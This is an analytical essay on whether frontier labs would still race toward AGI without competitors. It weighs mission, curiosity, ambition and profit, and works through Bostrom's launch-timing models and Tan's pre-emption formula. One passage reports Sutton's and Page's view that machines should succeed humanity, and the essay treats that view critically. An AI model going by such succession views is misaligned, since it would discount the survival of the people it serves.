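# Would AGI be developed quickly without any competitor? Mission, curiosity and ambition as motives

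## The question and the terms it needs

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Their leaders mostly attribute the speed of the work to competition with one another. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of these companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Several leaders say they would slow down if the others did.

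Some of them, though, chose this work before there was much of a race. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its aim, when hardly any other company named such a goal. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, entered the field in 2014. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he had started out as a biologist and was drawn to AI because he came to think it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. He wrote this twelve years later, in an essay that argues for legislation, so it is only modest evidence of what he felt at the time. His account does fit the dates, since in 2014 there was little of a race to fear losing.

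People may have one reason for building AGI and another for hurrying. The question is how much of the hurry would remain without competitors. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's reply to the employees' statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." Sinofsky meant this as a charge of bad faith. If he is right, something other than competition keeps the companies going, but his remark doesn't identify it.

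The question is a counterfactual about how quickly AGI would be developed if there were no competitors and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can rerun the history of AI under that condition, so the evidence has to be indirect, and vague terms do more harm than usual.

### AGI and the companies building it

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) defines it as AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring a system that pursues complex goals over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Defining AGI as AI that can do "most cognitive work" sets a lower bar than either. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human level, so a company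 that reaches AGI still has to decide whether to go on. That decision may come soon. Hassabis called AGI "close at hand" in August 2026, according to ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026).

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has Sam Altman as chief executive; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind since August 2026, when Hassabis stopped running it day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Other developers include younger companies such as Safe Superintelligence, led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Chinese companies such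 as Alibaba and DeepSeek. These firms seldom agree in public, but *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace, within nine hours of one another.

### Mission, curiosity and ambition

Three personal motives could keep such people going without a competitor. Mission is the belief that AGI will do great good. Curiosity is the wish to know whether AGI is possible and how to build it. Ambition is the wish for wealth, control, fame or a legacy.

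The three motives differ in what would satisfy them. A person moved only by mission should be content if AGI arrives and cures diseases, whoever built it, and should welcome a capable and careful competitor. A curious person wants the answer and could in principle get it from someone else's paper, though many scientists would feel cheated, partly of the pleasure of finding out and partly of the credit. The wish for credit is a form of ambition. An ambitious person is satisfied only by personally getting the money, power or recognition.

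Most people in the field are presumably motivated by some mixture of mission, curiosity and ambition. Mission is the most comfortable of these to admit, so leaders probably overstate it when they write about themselves.

The wish for control does not require a competitor to defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the idea that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. The people dominated need not be building AGI themselves, so someone who wanted power over governments or markets would still want it if every other AI lab had closed.

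A company's ordinary profit motive is separate from mission, curiosity and ambition, though it too survives without rivals. It belongs to the firm and its investors, and it would press on a chief executive who cared nothing for medicine, science or a place in history. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the AI companies as racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". Market share matters only when there are competitors, but a company without any could still want investor cash. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. That market would look even better to investors if Anthropic were the only seller. Profit and ambition overlap when a founder owns a large stake, but ambition concerns what the founder wants personally, while profit concerns what the company can earn for whoever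 owns it.

News reports and academic lists often separate competition from profit but draw no further distinctions. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition, profit motivations and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane give four reasons why the industry carries on towards AGI: it is technically feasible, it advances science, it promises profit, and a less scrupulous competitor would otherwise build it. Only the last reason requires a competitor. The list omits mission and personal ambition, and feasibility is hardly a motive. The claim behind it, that whatever is technically possible eventually happens, is a forecast that still depends on someone wanting to build AGI.

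### Motives that need a rival and motives that do not

Suppose a climber wants to stand on a peak that nobody has climbed. The climber would want this just as much if everyone else gave up mountaineering. A second climber, who had planned to leave at dawn, sets out at midnight only because she sees another party's tents in camp.

The first climber's motive for starting early is rival-independent, and the second's is rival-dependent. A rival-independent motive for building AGI soon would remain if every competitor vanished, while a rival-dependent motive exists only because someone else might build it first.

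Both definitions include the word "soon", which is easy to overlook. The climber will go up the unclimbed peak eventually, but may happily wait a week for better weather. Similarly, a researcher could be determined to build AGI without minding whether it took five years or twenty-five. Such a motive makes people persist, but whether it also makes them work quickly may depend on whether they are driven by mission, curiosity or ambition.

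Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing to AGI, which they define as acting mainly to get there faster than others. The case they respond to includes two kinds of reason for developing AGI quickly. One assumes that somebody else is racing or is likely to. Without that assumption, they write, "there is no urgent need to race to AGI oneself". The other is an argument from welfare, which does not depend on a competitor. If AGI that acts as its makers and users intend would bring great benefits, then, other things being equal, it is better to have those benefits earlier.

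A single person can hold both kinds of reason. Amodei's November essay gives two reasons why stopping AI development would be undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, and AI has great benefits. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives the same two. If authoritarian states had no AI projects, only the second reason would remain. The first is therefore rival-dependent, although its concern for the world at large makes it resemble a mission motive.

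Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a developer is hurrying because of rivals or for its own reasons. Let *b* be what a developer without rivals gains from having AGI a year sooner, *c* the expected harm from hurrying, chiefly a higher risk of disaster, and *r* the further loss from coming second. A developer on its own hurries if *b* > *c*, and one with a rival hurries if *b* + *r* > *c*. Companies usually say that *b* < *c* < *b* + *r*, meaning that they hurry only because they have rivals. The opposing claim is that *b* > *c*, meaning that they would hurry anyway. Both kinds of developer hurry when they have rivals, so they look the same from outside. Mission, curiosity, ambition and profit all contribute to *b*, so even proof that a lone developer would hurry would not show which of them was responsible. Haste also comes in degrees, and *b* could account for part of the present pace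 and *r* for the rest.

The comparison people make most often, to a prisoner's dilemma, depends on the same inequality. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbers to illustrate the view they criticise, though only the order of the numbers matters. Two actors get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would rather have 3 than 2. A lab leader who offers to slow down if everyone else does is claiming to have that preference, and so claiming that *b* is smaller than *c*. If *b* is larger, the 3 and the 2 change places. Game theorists call the resulting game deadlock. Both sides race, neither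 regrets it, and neither wants an agreement to slow down.

### Pace, distance and release

"Speed" has at least three meanings in arguments about AI. It can mean pace, which is how fast the capability of the best models rises. It can mean how far development goes before it stops, for instance at AGI or at some level of superintelligence. It can also mean time to release, which is how long a lab has a model before letting the public use it.

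A lab can be slow to release models and still develop them at full pace. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic already had this capability and could go on to build the next model.

Delaying a model's training is different from delaying its release. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both measures are relevant to the pace of development. Landymore introduces the news as Anthropic "holding off releasing its next model", which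 shows how easily ordinary reporting can confuse training delays with release delays.

The question of how far to go came up the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI and propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit of this kind does not by itself restrict how quickly developers reach it. Altman added, however, that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. A rising limit does restrain pace, because a developer that has reached it must wait for the next increase.

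A motive may affect one of these but not the others. Someone who believes in AGI's benefits has a reason to care about release as well as capability, because an unreleased model helps few patients. Curiosity can be satisfied without releasing a model. Someone who wants to be remembered as the first to build AGI might have no strong view on what should come after it.

### Three ways of removing competition

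A "world without competitors" can mean several things. Three versions are worth comparing:

- Foreign rivals only. Every AI project abroad disappears, and the American labs still have each other. This version answers the objection that a slowdown would let China catch up, which Berkowitz reports from the former Trump official David Sacks among others. It does not touch the fear that Fortune (2026) reports from experts, that a company slowing down alone would cede ground to less cautious rivals, since some of those rivals are American.
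- All rivals from today. One lab carries on and every other developer, at home and abroad, stops for good. The survivor keeps what it has built up under competition, including its models, computers and staff, and its promises to investors.
- All rivals from the start. Only one organisation ever tries to build AGI. Here the past changes too, and with it the money, talent and ideas that competition brought into the field.

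In the second and third versions, the remaining lab is a sole developer, meaning an AGI project with no current rival and no prospect of one. A potential entrant is someone who is not yet competing but would start if the leader slowed down. A fair test has to exclude potential entrants as well as current rivals, because a leader that fears new competition still has a rival-dependent reason to hurry.

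The result may also depend on which lab is left. A company with impatient shareholders and a small institute of curious scientists would each count as a sole developer, but they would not necessarily move at the same pace.

A world in which the labs have agreed to slow down differs from all of these. The rivals still exist and any of them might cheat, so some of the fear of coming second remains. The agreement also binds the developers that sign it, whereas a sole developer would have only its own reasons to hold back.

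## Belief in the benefits: the argument that every year of delay costs lives

A developer moved by mission can argue for haste without mentioning a competitor. The argument goes:

- AGI would cure most diseases and greatly extend life.
- About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that such medicine could treat.
- Waiting makes AGI only somewhat safer, and the extra safety is worth less than the lives lost in the meantime.
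- A well-meaning developer should therefore hurry, rival or no rival.

For each year that AGI arrives later, the world loses its benefits, above all the lives it could have saved. At 170,000 deaths a day, that is as many as 62 million lives a year, or about 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. As a rough rule, someone who counts only the survival of people alive today should accept a year's delay if it cuts the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This rule doesn't depend on who else is building AGI.

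If AGI comes a year later and every cure follows a year later too, the world goes through an extra year of preventable deaths. This holds even though cures would take time to arrive after AGI. Delay would cause fewer deaths if AGI turned out to be bad at medicine, or if medicine made the same progress without it.

### The benefits that Amodei expects

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that an AI system equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei has in mind, including the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

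Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that comes from a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about that system since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. He doubts, however, that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cell cultures and animal experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

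In the essay, Amodei sets aside the question of when AGI will arrive and starts his 5-to-10-year timeline when it does. He doesn't argue for reaching AGI sooner, but anyone who believes him has an obvious reason to want that.

Dario Amodei gave a more personal reason in 2025. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that his father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness, and that within four years a breakthrough turned that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei said that his father "died because of cures that could have happened a few years" earlier, and that it angered him when people called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down. Fortune (2025) reports that the death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems".

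The motive in this story does not involve a rival. Amodei was defending himself when he told the story, so he had reason to stress it, but it is probably sincere. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, gave Big Technology a similar explanation. Amodei also switched from theoretical physics to biology after his father's death, long before he had an AI company to defend.

The cure that came too late for Amodei's father was developed without AGI. The story is a reason to speed up medical research, but it is a reason to hurry AGI only if AGI is the best way to do that, as Amodei believes. In the same interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that he felt obliged to warn about AI's risks because its benefits could be so great. He told Big Technology that he gave these warnings "so that we don't have to slow down". Just over a year later, he endorsed a slower pace alongside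 the heads of rival labs. People were dying at much the same rate in both years, so he evidently doesn't base his view of the right pace only on the lives lost to delay.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill the patient at once, but without which the patient will die. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations to later work and says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

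His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

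The general version allows for quality of life as well as length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before AGI and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁ / (*q*₁*m*₀).

A benefit much smaller than 1,400 years could also justify a big gamble. If AGI added only 20 years to the 40 that people already expect, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67%.

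These thresholds assume that only the average matters. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By the same calculation, a launch certain to kill 97 in every 100 people would then be worthwhile, because the other three would live long enough to raise the average from 40 years to 42, but few people would accept such a launch. The 97% figure also assumes that the only alternative is never to launch, whereas a real developer could launch later, when the risk is lower.

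### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore lets the developer choose a launch date. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe at launch, and suppose safety work reduces it at a proportional rate of *k* a year. The developer should wait as long as another year brings more benefit than harm.

A year's wait has one cost. A fraction *m*₀ of people die before the launch, and each of them loses a (1 − *P*) chance of living another 1/*m*₁ years. It has two benefits: the risk falls by about *kP*, which is worth *kP*/*m*₁ years per person, and everyone gets to live through the year of waiting itself. The costs and benefits balance when

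*kP*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀).

Bostrom's appendix has the same condition, with *r* in place of *k*, and solves it for the waiting time. If the risk starts at *P*₀, the best wait is

*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*P*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that number is negative.

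With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400, *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, the threshold is about 19%, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall to that level. The table shows the results for other rates of safety progress.

| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
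| 0.3 | 7.5% | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |

The wait is shorter when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At *k* = 0.01, the first year of waiting would lower the risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5% of people died, so waiting is not worthwhile even at the start. At *k* = 1, the risk drops from 50% to about 2.5% within three years, and waiting longer gains little. The wait is longest at rates in between, when safety improves fast enough to justify waiting but slowly enough that it takes years.

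The starting risk matters just as much. With *k* = 0.1, a developer who puts it at 25% should wait 2.5 years, and one who puts it at 15% should launch at once. So two developers who care equally about saving lives could disagree about whether to hurry.

One simplification in the model exaggerates the harm of waiting. The model uses a constant yearly death risk of 1/40, which gives people an average of 40 more years but also implies that 200 million of today's eight billion people die each year. The true number is about 62 million, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Using the true death rate for *m*₀ lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6.5% and lengthens the best wait to about 20 years. But this understates the harm of waiting, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. By the model's logic, the best wait in this example is between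 9.5 and 20 years.

Bostrom also considers people who value benefits less the further off they are. If they discount the future at a rate of ρ a year, the threshold becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀ + ρ). In the example, a rate of 3% lengthens the wait from 9.5 to 11.6 years, because discounting removes much of the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight they give to the danger of dying soon.

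Discounting instead shortens the best wait if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer. If it were so good that life before AGI counted for almost nothing by comparison, the best wait would be 9.2 years without discounting and 3.4 years with a 3% rate, because impatient people want the better life to begin. Even then, launching immediately at a 50% risk would be a mistake, because waiting a little would improve the chance of getting the benefits, however large they are.

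### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom then replaces the developer's single choice of date with two periods, the time it takes to develop AGI and any deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go at a moderate pace before AGI exists, because researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how far the lessons apply to AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it in their research. He assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

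The threshold formula shows why this favours a short pause. While *k* is 1, the developer should wait until the risk falls to 2.4%, but once *k* has dropped to 0.03, it should launch at any risk below 44%. It should therefore wait through the period of rapid progress and launch soon after, unless the risk is still very high. In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

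He then lets the developer change how long development takes. In many cases, the best plan is to develop AGI faster than expected but still pause before deploying it, because faster development brings forward the stage when safety work is most productive.

People who cite the daily death toll as a reason for speed tend to overlook that Bostrom's argument supports fast development but often a delayed release. A lab that deployed AGI on the day it was ready would usually be launching too early by his reckoning. The case for fast development is also weaker if researchers can learn nearly as much about safety from today's models as they would from AGI, since reaching AGI early would then do less to improve safety.

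Competition matters most during the pause before launch. Bostrom points out that a leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, but that leads are currently only a few months long. A sole developer could pause for as long as the risk warranted. So if a developer's only motive were concern for the sick and dying, removing every rival might have little effect on the pace of development and mainly lengthen the pause before launch.

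Bostrom even worries that a single dominant developer might never launch. He compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The people in charge might also always be healthy, with decades left to live, and each group might prefer to leave the launch to the next. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this.

### Whether waiting makes AGI safer

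In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both judgements fit the 0.8-point rule. A ten-point cut would prevent 800 million expected deaths, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. A one-point cut would prevent 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million who would die in ten years at the present rate. Barnett himself estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths.

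Barnett favours speed because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. In his view, halting AI development would mostly interrupt that process.

This is a serious challenge to both Bostrom's pause and slower development. If safety comes mainly from widespread use, a developer learns little by keeping a finished system in the laboratory. But the aviation industry could learn from crashes because nearly everyone in the world was still alive after each one, and nobody could learn from an AI system that killed everyone. Learning by use works for AI only if smaller failures come first and resemble the larger ones, and Barnett's examples don't show that they would.

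### Medicine without AGI

The harm from delay also depends on medical progress in the meantime. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing, if they arrived without AGI, could push back the best launch date considerably. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer AGI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A firm expectation of such a treatment would be enough to make waiting sensible, even before the treatment existed.

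Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI could achieve this. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depend on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects the conquest of ageing or cancer to need similarly broad economic progress, which only general-purpose AI would speed up enough. He adds that the general abilities that make such systems useful also make them dangerous.

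Neither of them can say when ordinary research would have produced the same treatments, but Amodei's prediction implies that human biologists would make the same progress without AI in 50 to 100 years. On that view, AGI would bring most of these cures forward by decades rather than make them possible. A child born today might live to benefit either way, so delay would do the most harm to people who are already old or ill.

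A launch date that suits the average person will be too late for some and dangerously early for others. By the formula, with *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait less than a month, while someone who expects another 70 should want to wait more than 14 years.

### Future generations

All these calculations leave out people who don't yet exist. Bostrom (2003) included them in *Astronomical Waste* and reached a very different conclusion. He started by estimating how much is lost through delay. On his most conservative estimate, humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives for each second it delays settling its own supercluster of galaxies. This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

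Bostrom argued that the number of lives at stake is a reason to put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, while extinction would lose all of it. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

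If the waiting rule is applied to a future of a billion years, each year of delay would lose a billionth of the total. With safety improving at *k* = 0.1, the developer should wait until the risk is about one in 100 million, which would take nearly 180 years from a starting risk of 50%. This is only an illustration, because it assumes steady progress in safety throughout and ignores the danger that something else destroys humanity first. But the starting risk and the rate of safety progress are the same as in the 9.5-year example, so the longer wait comes entirely from changing which people are counted.

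Bostrom's two papers are consistent. In 2003 he said that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance speed against safety, because those people need the technology to arrive while they're alive. In his 2026 paper he works out that balance.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to publish that half of the analysis now. He thinks readers will take it as advice to rush, and that Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one moral view. He adds that many people care about future generations, so counting only the length and quality of their own lives leaves out some of what they want.

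Barnett responds to *Astronomical Waste* differently, arguing that nobody can predict the effects of today's policies over billions of years, so the harm that delay does to people now should carry more weight. He also points out that an AI system that destroyed humanity could survive and build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid might leave the universe empty. He thinks this would be terrible for the eight billion people the AI would kill, but not the permanent loss of all future life that Bostrom had in mind.

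Uncertainty about the distant future is a fair reason to distrust the larger numbers, but a weaker reason to ignore future people altogether, since extinction is one of the few events whose long-term effect on humanity is easy to predict. The point about AI surviving humanity matters only to someone who thinks an AI civilisation would be worth roughly as much as a human one.

### Who may accept the risk

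In Bostrom's comparison, a patient decides whether to have an operation, but an AI developer would be more like a surgeon who operated on everyone without asking. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who is carrying you and your two closest relatives when a bridge begins to lift. He offers to jump the gap, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and nearly any passenger would refuse.

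The taxi story understates the case for haste, because speeding saves only five minutes, while AGI might add centuries to people's lives. But it does show that the driver needs the passenger's consent to take the risk. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

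A defender of speed can answer that delay is also imposed on people, since someone who dies next year of a disease that AGI would have cured never agreed to wait. But most people think that exposing others to a deadly danger requires more permission than failing to rescue them from one. A developer who shares that view can't justify a launch just by showing that it raises average life expectancy. They would have to persuade the public first, which would be easier if no rival were about to launch without asking.

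### Machine successors

Some people don't think it would be a catastrophe for AI to replace humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that machines will inevitably take over from people, and that people should welcome the change and prepare for it. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark gives a second-hand account of a private argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the universe.

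Someone with this view could want to build AGI even if nobody else were trying, but the view creates little urgency. If what matters is a civilisation of machines lasting billions of years, it makes almost no difference whether it begins in 2030 or 2080, as Bostrom's reasoning about galaxies implies. The view mainly weakens the case for caution. A developer who sees human extinction as a smaller loss, or no loss at all, has less reason to wait for safety work, so even a modest wish for speed could make them hurry.

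## The wish to get there before someone worse

Some founders argue that someone will build AGI whatever they do, and that a careless or power-hungry developer could do terrible harm with it, so a careful developer should get there first. This reason for building AGI sounds as unselfish as saving lives, but it depends on a rival.

The argument also assumes that the careful developer could change the outcome by getting there first. Without rivals, no one else would build AGI if that developer waited, so the argument gives no reason to hurry.

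### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI's founders put this argument in writing before the company existed. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

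Altman wrote this privately, years before he had a large AI business to defend, so it is better evidence of his motives than a press release. But he was also asking Musk, a rich man, for help, and may have picked an argument he expected Musk to like. He didn't say whether he would have stopped AI if he could.

Fear of Google and DeepMind soon affected the founders' decisions about money. In November 2015 Musk told Greg Brockman that $100 million in funding would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and that they should announce $1 billion. In December Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the new recruits "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. By February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency".

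So the fear of a worse winner created pressure for speed as well as a determination to keep going. The spending is weaker evidence of actual pace, because some of it went on outbidding DeepMind for people who would have cost less without that competition.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise fits the argument well because it would be a great sacrifice for someone who wants to be remembered for building AGI, but none for someone who only wants it to be in good hands.

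The promise had limits, since the Charter named no outside judge of which projects were safety-conscious. Keeping the promise also would not necessarily slow AGI development, because a project two years from AGI might finish sooner with OpenAI's help. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't repeat the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside, although Altman doesn't explicitly withdraw the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

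Altman's description of the danger has changed too. In 2015 he worried about Google getting there first. Desmarais reports that he has since compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that nobody should have the ring. If he now fears anyone holding AGI alone, that fear would apply to any sole developer, even OpenAI.

### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it wasn't focusing enough on safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. His sister Daniela, also an Anthropic co-founder, describes the departure differently, saying that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). On her account, they had their own vision and did not need a worse company to react against.

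In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its models should behave and why, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument doesn't cover the case where powerful AI would not be developed anyway.

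An earlier document, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, gives another reason for working at the frontier. It says safety researchers need access to the best models, because large models differ in kind from small ones and some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. Anthropic adds that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take "centuries rather than years or decades", which a company in a hurry for its own reasons would have little cause to volunteer.

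Anthropic has since used the same argument to loosen its own commitments. In February 2026, it split its safety policy into measures it will take whatever others do and measures it recommends to the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone to put protections in place. Another reason for the change was unrelated to rivals. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because admitting it could trigger expensive protections or even a pause.

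Musk launched xAI in July 2023 as protection against OpenAI, which he had helped to found less than eight years earlier to guard against Google. He presented xAI as a truth-seeking alternative to both companies. Hagy (2023) describes Musk and Altman as racing each other because each fears that AI could wipe out humanity and wants a version that shares human interests.

The fear that someone worse will build AGI first helps explain why there are now so many frontier labs, since each new lab gave the others one more competitor to worry about. But it can't explain why the first of them, DeepMind, was founded in 2010, when it had hardly any competitors.

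### Why the most frightened may hurry most

The economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the argument into a formula. Two developers compete, and whoever deploys AGI first takes the whole prize. The symbols are:

- *V*, the value of AGI to the winner if it is safe;
- *I*, the cost of deploying it;
- *D*, the cost of a catastrophe to each developer, whoever causes it;
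- π_self, the chance that the developer's own AGI would be safe, in its own opinion;
- π_rival, the chance that the rival's AGI would be safe, also in the developer's opinion.

A developer that goes first can expect

π_self*V* − (1 − π_self)*D* − *I*.

If the rival goes first, the developer gets none of the prize but still suffers any catastrophe, so it can expect

−(1 − π_rival)*D*.

The gain from going first is the difference between the two:

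π_self*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is the harm the developer expects to prevent by keeping a less careful rival from deploying first.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200. The developer thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. Going first is worth 90 − 20 − 10 = 60, and coming second is worth −60. The gain from going first is therefore 120, and the saviour premium makes up 200 × 0.2 = 40 of it.

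Now remove the rival. If the developer holds back, nobody deploys AGI, and the payoff is zero instead of −60. The gain from deploying falls to

π_self*V* − *I* − (1 − π_self)*D*.

The saviour premium is gone, so the fear of catastrophe is now only a reason to wait. Setting π_rival to 1 in the earlier formula gives the same answer, because a rival that never launches anything is perfectly safe. The table shows the effect of raising the cost of catastrophe.

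| Cost of catastrophe (*D*) | Saviour premium | Gain from going first, with a rival | Gain from deploying, with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| 500 | 100 | 180 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 280 | −20 |

More fear makes the developer keener to deploy if it has a rival and less keen if it doesn't. Once *D* passes 800, a lone developer would not deploy until it had made its AGI safer. Tan concludes that a warning shot, meaning an AI disaster that doesn't kill everyone, would speed up the race if it made all developers more afraid and they trusted their own safety work more than their rivals'.

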